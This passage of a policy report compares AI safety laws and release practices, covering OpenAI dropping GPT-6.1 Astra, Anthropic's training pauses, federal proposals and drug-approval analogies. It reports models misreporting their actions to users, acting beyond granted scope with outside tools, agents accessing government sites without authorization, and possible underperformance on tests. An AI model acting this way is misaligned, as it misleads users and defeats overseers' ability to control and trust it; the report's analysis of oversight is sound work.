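*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's general approach. Companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The disclosures also give legislators a better basis for later laws. According to the report, however, the checking is underdeveloped. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents, and it has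 not yet prepared for AI that fully automates AI research. It must also decide how detailed the frameworks should be. This directly affects release-day reports, because a vague framework commits the company to very little.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, compare with California's.

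| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, if computing cost over $100 million | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
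| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and effectively a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Illinois raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

The Illinois audit is the most important addition. An independent auditor will report each year on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor could find out whether the assessments a company summarised on release day were complete by then. But, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, the audits test each company against its own standards. They will also come late, since at the 2026 pace of releases a developer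 may have released several more models before the auditor reports on one.

### One release under both sets of rules

In the invented example from earlier, the developer of a coding model signed its risk judgement on 1 March, released the model on 2 March and published its report in mid-April. Suppose this happens in 2027, and the developer has signed the EU Code, counts as a large developer in California and last sent the state a summary on internal use on 15 January.

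| Date in 2027 | What happens | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 400 engineers start using the model; full testing begins | Light tests at the company's own trigger points | The next internal-use summary is due on 15 April |
| 16 February | Two weeks remain before release | Last day to approve the safety framework | The framework must already be online |
| 26 February | Testing reaches its 20th business day | The suggested minimum is complete | No fixed testing period |
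| 1 March | The safety committee signs | The full assessment must show acceptable risk | The company's framework governs the decision |
| 2 March | Customers get the model | Interim report goes to the AI Office | Transparency report goes online |
| 9 March | The company learns that the model contributed to a serious computer break-in | First incident report due by 14 March | Report due by 24 March, if the break-in meets the state's definition |
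| 23 March | 15 business days have passed | Last day for the full Model Report | Nothing due |
| 15 April | Three months have passed since the last summary | Nothing due | Internal-use summary goes to the state |
| 4 May | The company adds a tool that lets the model work unattended for days | New assessment and updated report must come first | New transparency report, if this is a substantial modification |
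| Early November | Six months have passed since the updated report in May | Another updated report due, unless an exception applies | Nothing due |

Mid-April is now about three weeks too late for the AI Office and six weeks too late for California. On release day, the public can read a summary of the test results, which the EU's interim report need not include. The AI Office can read the Californian summary too, so each set of rules partly fills a gap in the other. California, however, doesn't receive a summary covering the engineers' use of the model until ten weeks after that use began.

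The two systems differ more if part of the assessment is unfinished on 1 March, for example because the laboratory study on biological weapons needs another month. The EU signatory must either wait or show that the risk is acceptable without the study, by allowing a wide enough safety margin. In California, the company may release the model as long as its framework permits this and its report isn't misleading about what the company has assessed.

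Suppose the company goes ahead, and the study ends on 2 April and shows that volunteers did much better with the model than the company had assumed. Under the Code, the company must repeat the assessment and restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is no longer acceptable, and the Commission can compel it to do so if it refuses. SB 53 contains no such duty. The company would have to withdraw the model only if its own framework required it, and the penalty for ignoring the framework would be at most $1 million per violation.

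## Holding a model back until the evidence is ready

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it was voluntarily holding a model back. OpenAI dropped a model that had done badly in its tests. Anthropic postponed training, releases and some internal work to allow time to improve its safeguards. Both companies had also published proposals for federal laws requiring every large developer to provide safety evidence, though they disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

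### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna about three weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It planned to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, but announced on 28 September that it would not. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, researchers had reported problems with the model during internal testing, when the planned launch was only days or weeks away.

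GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization".

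These faults are worse in combination. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent copies the files to an outside storage service but reports only that the folder is tidy. The user can't undo the copying because they don't know about it.

OpenAI already had a bad result, so it didn't have to decide how long to wait for missing evidence. The decision was also easier because a predecessor had been tested in the same way. OpenAI could see that the new model was more deceptive than the old one without first setting an acceptable level of deception. This comparison works less well for a model with an entirely new ability, because there is no earlier score.

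News reports differed on whether the model might still come out. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release the model. "Scrapping", the word in Zeff's report, fits best with OpenAI's plan to work next on the safety of later, more capable models.

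OpenAI's handling of internal use is less clear. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without authorization. It said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause in training doesn't prevent staff from using an existing model. NPR reported that Jain assured reporters OpenAI was committed to making the model safe both in its own testing and in users' hands, but that leaves open whether engineers could keep using it for everyday work. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had announced limits on internal work with GPT-6 Astra. The question matters more for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that oversteps its permissions and misreports its actions is also a danger to its developer's own systems.

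Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but didn't want such decisions left to companies. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected their comments the next day. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement holds on other tests. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and wanted governments to write enforceable rules.

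Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also pointed out that tests on a single agent can't always predict how a group will behave, so a tendency to ignore limits might grow when many agents work together. But the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

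That gap may be typical of withheld models. System cards and California's SB 53 reports come only with a release. The public may therefore see less evidence about a model that fails its tests than about one that passes, even though other developers could learn more from the failure.

OpenAI probably lost less by dropping the model because it releases models so quickly. Customers had received GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and a stronger model was already expected. A company that releases one frontier model a year would lose far more by dropping it.

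### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced several delays at once. They apply to different stages and end in different ways.

| What Anthropic is delaying | When the delay ends | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | In January at the earliest, after at least six weeks | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment |
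| General release of new frontier models | When its filters against misuse are good enough | The filters were below the standard that more capable models require |
| Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | To try out a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. No incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. The company may extend the six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

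The pause on general release had already pushed back some launches. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that, in the same period, Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The six-week delay in the headline applies to the start of pretraining and is separate from the pause on releases, which has no fixed length.

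Of these measures, the release pause comes closest to a true exit condition, because it ends when Anthropic's filters meet a standard. But Anthropic sets that standard and decides when the filters meet it. Outsiders could check the decision only if the company published the standard and the test results.

The wait lasts a fixed 14 days, so its value depends on what testers do in that time. It is still a large improvement on the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview. Because the wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable, staff could in principle use the model for other work during it and watch for the kind of behaviour that the 24-hour check missed.

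The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That wording could exempt many models, presumably including Claude Opus 5.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland added that this is probably a slight underestimate.

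Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six-week wait, so when training begins they can use better methods than they would have had in November. On this estimate, the wait postpones the danger by about two to three days.

Lifland expects more from waiting periods that apply to one model after another:

| Measure | Delay until AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
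|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

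Even if the danger is delayed by only an estimated two or three days, the six weeks can serve Anthropic's stated purpose of improving its security and alignment work before training a stronger model. If the company uses the time well, its safeguards gain six weeks of work, which is a good result for a developer whose assessment is behind schedule. But the estimate undermines any claim that the delay gives the rest of the world much time to prepare.

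### Three proposals for federal law

None of these decisions binds the company that made it, let alone its competitors. The 2026 proposals would give outsiders a formal role in deciding whether a model is ready, but they differ in how much power outsiders would have.

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, and Khan (2026) reviewed it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Before releasing a model, developers would have to submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. CAISI would have no power to block a release even if it finished on time and found serious problems.

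Anthropic followed eight days later with a proposal that did include such a power. In the accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a qualified third party should test the models and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that aren't safe enough. Amodei explained that Anthropic had earlier supported laws limited to disclosure, including SB 53, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. In Amodei's view, the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview had ended that uncertainty.

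Anthropic's detailed framework (2026) is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would have to produce a risk report at least every six months and a system card whenever they release a materially more capable model.

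Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator. But the evaluator's main duty would be to review the latest risk report, which might predate the newest model. This part of the framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a release. A model could therefore go into use based on its developer's own tests, whereas an aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers.

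Anthropic offers several options for when and how a government agency could then intervene. The agency might act if a required document is missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

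To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these measures, with temporary orders available in an emergency. They could also forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. An agency that suspected a danger could then act only if someone else's report identified that danger, or if the agency found a fault in how the report's author had conducted the review.

Such protections slow government action, but there is a case for them because a government that can act within hours can also make mistakes that quickly. Two days after the framework came out, the US government issued the order that took Fable 5 offline, on grounds that Anthropic disputes.

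By November, Amodei was asking for stronger rules that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models, and embedded evaluators would monitor the companies. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, under a defined procedure.

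| Proposal | Who assesses | By when | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | Before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline | Nobody |
| Anthropic, June | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Developer: at release and at least every six months. Evaluator: at regular intervals | A government agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Amodei, November | The developer, government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Developer: whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins | The government, for training, internal use and release |

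Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is necessary.

### What happens when the assessors fall behind

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that the strength of this kind of rule depends on the capacity of the agency behind it. If CAISI lacks the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, developers can wait for the deadline to pass.

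This could happen quickly. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each finishes a model every eight weeks, and the agency has one team that needs four weeks per model, about as long as the EU Code suggests for testing. The team can then assess only two of every five models. If companies may release the other three at the deadline, those models reach the public without a government assessment. If companies have to wait, each gets a turn only once every 20 weeks. Three teams would be enough to prevent both outcomes.

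The law therefore has to specify who bears the burden of a late assessment. Under OpenAI's plan the public does, since the model is released unexamined. Anthropic's framework shifts the burden toward the developer, because an evaluator's lack of time could be a reason to block the developer's next model. That gives companies an interest in well-staffed evaluators, but a careful developer may lose weeks through no fault of its own.

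More staff wouldn't solve the whole problem. Khan notes that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI, and that OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop them later with the companies it is supposed to test. Even definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

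OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws such as SB 53. If Congress did that before CAISI could do its job, Khan warns, the state rules would be gone with no working replacement. Amodei's position avoids this danger. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

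Another way to add capacity is to license private assessors. Anthropic accepts that there is no mature market for this yet and that companies would be tempted to choose the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign the best ones at random, paid from a common fund. These precautions are sensible but would take time to set up. Khan thinks a government-run service could be faster and more independent, since there are so few developers to examine. The government would still have to acquire the necessary methods, access and skilled people, most of which the companies now have.

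On balance, the shortage of assessors is a reason to assess only a few models at first rather than to let untested ones through. A law could require the full outside assessment only for models that are materially more capable than their predecessors, as Anthropic proposes for system cards. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which models qualify, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to describe each advance as small.

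### Whether waiting rewards careless rivals

The usual commercial objection is that a company that waits falls behind competitors that don't. Anthropic made this argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Its decisions in November suggest that short delays are tolerable, at least for a company near the front. Amodei even sees an advantage in delaying, because good practices help Anthropic recruit, and rivals that lose candidates as a result tend to copy those practices.

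Mowshowitz is sceptical of this theory. A company has to stay near the lead to have much influence of this kind, and staying there encourages the others to go faster. The influence is also weak when the least careful developer doesn't mind losing those recruits. A legal requirement works better in that case, since every developer it covers has to wait for the same evidence.

It wouldn't apply to Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This response is convincing for a delay of a few weeks to finish an assessment.

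The argument is much less convincing for delays that add up. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Both can be right, because they have different amounts of safety in mind. A law that makes companies finish their tests before release would have a modest effect on the race, and it would not help answer the larger question of how to control much more capable systems.

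### Internal use before release

A rule that applies only at release comes too late for the risks of internal use, because by then the model may already have helped build its successor. OpenAI's plan puts its government evaluation before release. Anthropic's June framework goes a little further, because its risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. But those reports could be up to six months apart.

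Amodei's November proposal meets this objection by requiring an assessment when internal use begins. Lifland supports giving the government power to block internal use too, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is too young to settle them. Lifland would still rather have the government make those decisions than leave them to companies that profit from going ahead.

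Lifland also prefers a different main instrument, a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Its practical advantage is that nobody needs to judge whether a model's safety evidence is good enough. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to caps but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building better ones. That incentive works only if the assessors can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

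Requiring complete evidence before any internal use would go too far, because some of that evidence comes only from use, as it did with Mythos Preview. Internal use therefore has to expand in stages, starting with a small, closely monitored group and adding people and permissions as results come in. Anthropic did something like this with the frontier model whose internal use it limited in the autumn. A law could require every developer to do the same, and could bar a new model from capabilities research during the early stages. Enforcement would be difficult, because a regulator can see when a product goes on sale but not when an engineer starts using an unreleased model. Evaluators embedded in the company could see this, but they would need to be able to report it to the government without the company's permission.

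## Drugs approved before the confirming trial

For more than thirty years, drug regulators have let companies sell some drugs before the evidence is complete, on stated conditions. Unlike Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, these companies normally have to agree in advance which study they will finish and by when. Regulators have also had to deal with companies that missed those dates and with drugs that failed the study.

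### Accelerated approval in the United States

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug improves how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. These outcomes, called clinical endpoints, can take years to measure. Many people with AIDS could not wait that long, and in 1992 the FDA began granting accelerated approval.

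Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement used in place of the clinical outcome. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients get the benefit that the surrogate predicted. For example, it may take years to learn whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, but scans can show much sooner whether their tumours have stopped growing. The company can start selling the drug based on the scans while it continues to track survival.

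*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a surrogate has to predict how the outcome changes when a treatment changes the surrogate, and that correlation with the outcome isn't enough. The FDA accepts LDL cholesterol results for full approval because the evidence that lower LDL means fewer heart attacks and strokes is so strong. For accelerated approval, a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, so regulators and companies expect some drugs approved this way to fail.

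Surrogates also reveal little about harm. In 2008 the FDA granted Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials found no such delay and no gain in survival, partly because the treatment caused deaths. During a trial, a safety board monitors the data and can stop the study, but no such board monitors patients who take the same drug on prescription.

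### The EU's one-year licence

The EU's version is the conditional marketing authorisation. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) allows one when clinical data are incomplete, if four things are true:

- The known benefits of the drug outweigh its risks.
- The company will probably be able to supply the missing data.
- The drug meets an unmet medical need, because no satisfactory treatment exists or because it would be a major improvement.
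- The benefit of having the drug available immediately outweighs the risk that comes from the missing data.

The licence lists "specific obligations", which are studies the company must complete, each with a deadline. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes this list. The company must tell patients in the packet leaflet that the licence is conditional.

A conditional licence lasts one year. The company must apply for renewal within about six months of receiving it and include an interim report on its studies. An EMA committee then has 90 days to give a public opinion on whether the benefits still outweigh the risks and whether any obligation or deadline should change. Once the company has met all its obligations, the committee can recommend a full licence.

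If the company applies on time, the old licence stays valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes. The Commission wanted drugs to leave the market only for public health reasons. OpenAI's June proposal for US law has a similar default for late government tests, but EU regulators assess a drug before it first goes on sale.

Accelerated approval in the United States does not expire. The FDA has to start proceedings to remove a drug, and removal could take years, as it did with Makena.

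### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a baby too early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | A government-run trial with 463 women finds about a third fewer births before 37 weeks |
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval and requires a larger trial |
| 2019 | The larger trial finds no benefit; in October, outside advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
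| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 14 October 2020 | The manufacturer asks for a hearing |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| 17–19 October 2022 | At the hearing, advisers vote 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market |
| 5 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval with immediate effect |

Preventing early births is meant to protect babies, but the 2003 trial had not shown fewer deaths or less serious illness among newborns, which it was not designed to measure. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a surrogate that was reasonably likely to predict healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, with nearly four times as many women, found no reduction in early births and no improvement in the babies' health.

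The drug's makers could have withdrawn it at any time, but they had strong reasons not to. Makena brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year between 2015 and 2019, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. The trial also ran years late, and during the delay another company bought the drug's owner. Covis Pharma, the last owner, fought the withdrawal until after the hearing. Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reports that Covis then offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily but wanted 21 weeks to wind down sales.

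The FDA could also have acted sooner. It already had the power to withdraw a drug if the company did not pursue its trial diligently, but it let the trial run late. After the advisers' vote in 2019, the agency took a year to propose withdrawal, ten months to grant a hearing, 14 months to hold it and nearly six months to decide. The whole process took more than twice as long as Avastin's, according to Citeline's *Makena Vs. Avastin*.

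Witten (2023), the FDA official who presided over the hearing, writes in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* that the company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its data. Witten mentions no such deadline for the FDA. The acting head of the agency had worked on Makena before and had to step aside. Witten then spent about a year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions for the advisers and choosing the panel members.

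The FDA didn't have to act even after a failed trial, because the law provides only that it "may" withdraw approval. There were also serious arguments for waiting. No other approved drug prevented early births, and the first panel of advisers was almost evenly split. Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and that Makena might still help those at high risk. FDA staff looked for a group of women who had benefited and found none. One adviser said the evidence was back to "square zero" and pointed out that no trial can prove that a drug has no effect.

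Covis wanted to keep selling the drug, with a narrower label, during another trial, which BioPharma Dive reports would have taken four to six years. The FDA considered the trial infeasible because few women would accept any chance of a placebo if they could get the real drug from a doctor. The patients' representative on the panel said that in their place she would have found a way to get the drug. Another adviser instead expected women to refuse to join a trial of a drug the FDA had just rejected. Most of the panel thought it was wrong to leave a drug on sale to help its maker study it.

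Doctors could decide on their own to stop prescribing Makena, and its use fell by nearly half after the trial. But one woman who took it in about 2020 told BioPharma Dive that her doctors had said the benefits outweighed the risks and hadn't mentioned that the approval was conditional.

More than 310,000 women received Makena in its 12 years on the market, according to a Los Angeles Times figure cited in Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. About eight of those years passed before the confirming trial's results came out. A quicker hearing would have shortened Makena's time on the market by up to four years, and a quicker trial could have shortened it by more.

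The same kind of permission worked well for Keytruda, a cancer drug made by Merck. The FDA granted it accelerated approval for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, in 2014 and full approval in 2015. Patients who took it were much more likely to be alive ten years later than patients on older treatments. Merck says accelerated approval brought the drug to patients about three years sooner. The gain for melanoma patients may have been smaller, since full approval followed so quickly, but more of them would have died if the drug had been delayed by even one year.

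### How often the evidence came late

Makena was an unusually bad case, and evidence that arrives late is a much more common problem. A later review by the Inspector General of the US health department covered 24 drugs with accelerated approval. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) reports that the approval process raised serious concerns for only three of them, including Makena's active ingredient.

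| Drugs | Provisional approvals | Made full | Trials or obligations still open | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1992–2021 | 278 | About half | 104 | 13% |
| EU, July 2006–June 2016 | 30 | 11 | 17 | 2 |
| EU cancer drugs approved 2017–2022, as of March 2025 | 26 | 10 | 14 | 2 |

The American figures come mostly from *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the HHS Inspector General. Of the 104 applications with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one trial that had passed its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. The government's health insurance programmes had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the 18 drugs covered by those 35 applications.

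This count understates how often trials run late because it excludes any trial that had finished by May 2022, even if it finished late, as Makena's did.

The EU's record for its first ten years looks better, partly because regulators extended some deadlines. EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation* reports that companies submitted only four of 57 sets of results more than a month after the deadline. Regulators had granted extensions for 24 of 83 obligations, 11 of them by more than a year, and had moved the deadline for the last study of one thyroid cancer drug by almost five years. Measured against the original dates, as the Inspector General measured, the two systems' records are probably similar. Some extensions had welcome causes. One company had to wait longer for survival results because patients were living longer than expected.

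A conditional licence lasts one year, but the 11 drugs that earned a full licence took about four years on average to do so, and the slowest took just over seven. Provisional permits in some other industries have lasted for decades. EU regulators revoked no conditional licences in those ten years. In November 2016, when the required study of the drug Translarna failed to confirm that its benefits outweighed its risks, the EMA committee recommended a new study.

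The best newer evidence covers cancer drugs. In *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed 26 conditionally approved drugs until March 2025, when over half still had only conditional approval. The median time to a full licence or a withdrawal was about four and a half years. The initial evidence was thin, because nearly all the main studies had no comparison group and half had about 100 patients or fewer.

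Missed deadlines explain only part of the wait. Ten of the 14 drugs that were still conditional had not reached their last deadline, which regulators had set between almost three and seven and a half years after approval. The other four had passed their last listed deadline, one by three years. The study doesn't show whether those companies were late or regulators wanted more data. One of the two withdrawals followed a recommendation not to renew the licence, so the yearly renewal has led to the removal of at least one drug.

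### The American reform of December 2022

Congress changed the rules on 29 December 2022, too late for Makena, because the new withdrawal procedure did not apply to cases already under way. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act made three main changes:

- The FDA can require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. It can also set enrolment targets and milestones, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains.
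- Companies must report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure.

Before the reform, the FDA could urge a company to start its trial early but could not require it. A senior FDA official recalled in RAPS's *FDA and industry support fixes* that if a drug met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no". Under guidance issued in 2025 and quoted by Clinical Leader (2026), the agency does not intend to approve a drug until a required trial is under way. The company must have started enrolling patients, shown progress and set a realistic completion date.

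Companies seem to have responded quickly. Of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, 10 had a confirmatory trial under way or completed, according to Citeline's *FDORA Effect*. Starting the trial early appears to speed up full approval. In FDA data on cancer drugs, reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, full approval took an average of three years if the trial was already running at accelerated approval and 4.9 years if it started afterwards. Some of that difference may be because companies are keener to start trials for promising drugs.

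Starting the trial early also makes it easier to find volunteers, because fewer people join once they can get the drug outside a trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies and insurers, and the companies largely agreed that the rule was an improvement for this reason.

The reform's effect on withdrawals is harder to judge. Under the new procedure, the FDA removed Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so. Under the old law, Makena's removal took 30 months, but Avastin's withdrawal for breast cancer took only 11, so much of Makena's delay came from how people handled that case. Withdrawals of cancer approvals rose from six between 1999 and 2021 to 25 since then, though the FDA's campaign to review these approvals began before the reform. The time cancer drugs took to reach full approval had also been falling for years.

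The FDA has kept a good deal of discretion over whether a confirmatory trial must be running before it approves a drug. In September 2025 it approved a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, although enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to begin until early 2026. Requiring a running trial might have left patients without the drug, because its small manufacturer had planned to pay for the trial with money earned from the approval.

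The FDA's use of its discretion after failed trials has been more troubling. The liver drug Ocaliva failed to show a benefit in 2024, and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA refused full approval but left the drug on sale while it considered more data, then asked the company to withdraw it in 2025. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in children, missed the main goal of its trial, but the FDA gave it full approval for patients who could still walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA abruptly demanded a halt to shipments, then partly reversed itself when families protested. The reform let the FDA withdraw drugs faster but didn't settle which results should lead to withdrawal.

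### What carries over to AI models

The most useful rule to copy is that the missing study must have started before the product goes into use. An AI developer could be required to name the study, recruit its participants and publish a completion date before release. A study of whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack needs a group working without that model, which is harder to arrange once everyone can use it. The people who judge the result also need a deadline, or a dispute can drag on as it did with Makena.

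The European test of unmet need would also be valuable because it requires a regulator to ask what people would lose by waiting for the missing data. Security teams that needed Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers did would have had a good answer, unlike a company that wants to replace an adequate chatbot with a slightly better one.

Long confirming trials suit drugs better than AI models because a drug is a fixed molecule. Results that arrive after eight years still apply to the substance doctors are prescribing. AI developers update and replace their models, so a four-year study of a frontier model would describe a product its customers had stopped using long before. Makers of medical software that changes after approval face the same difficulty.

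A drug also has a stated use and a measured dose. Makena's label specified one group of women and one weekly injection, and researchers could count early births in that group. Preterm birth is common enough for a trial with fewer than 2,000 women to show whether the drug made a difference. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and the gravest harm, such as a biological attack, might come from one user among hundreds of millions. Researchers cannot run a trial that waits for such an attack. For these risks, a developer's slow laboratory study is a better surrogate than its quick tests, but it still does not measure the harm itself.

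A drug company wants its surrogate endpoint to show a large effect, and regulators have learned to be suspicious when it does. But an AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually benefits from a low score, so an assessor has to check whether the tests were too easy to fail or the model performed below its ability.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who consents to the risk. A patient who takes an unproven drug bears most of the risk and stands to gain most of the benefit, and can give informed consent if the doctor explains that the evidence is incomplete. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model may never have used it, so a warning label, which is an important protection in medicine, would not help them.

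Doctors can stop a drug one patient at a time, watching for side effects, without changing other patients' treatment. When the FDA withdrew Makena, some doses were still in pharmacies and doctors' offices, and the agency's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* acknowledged that some doctors might use them up. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can prevent use after withdrawal, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a developer that has published the model's weights can't.

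## Reactors and pesticides: provisional permits that lasted for years

Drugs with a conditional licence in the EU took about four years on average to get a full one, while the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey took 22 years. Provisional licences like Oyster Creek's ran for at most 18 months, but American rules let a plant keep operating while the regulator considered its application for a full licence. Pesticide makers in the United States could similarly keep selling a product with missing safety data after the data were due, and the regulator had no reliable way of knowing that the data were late.

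### The provisional operating licence

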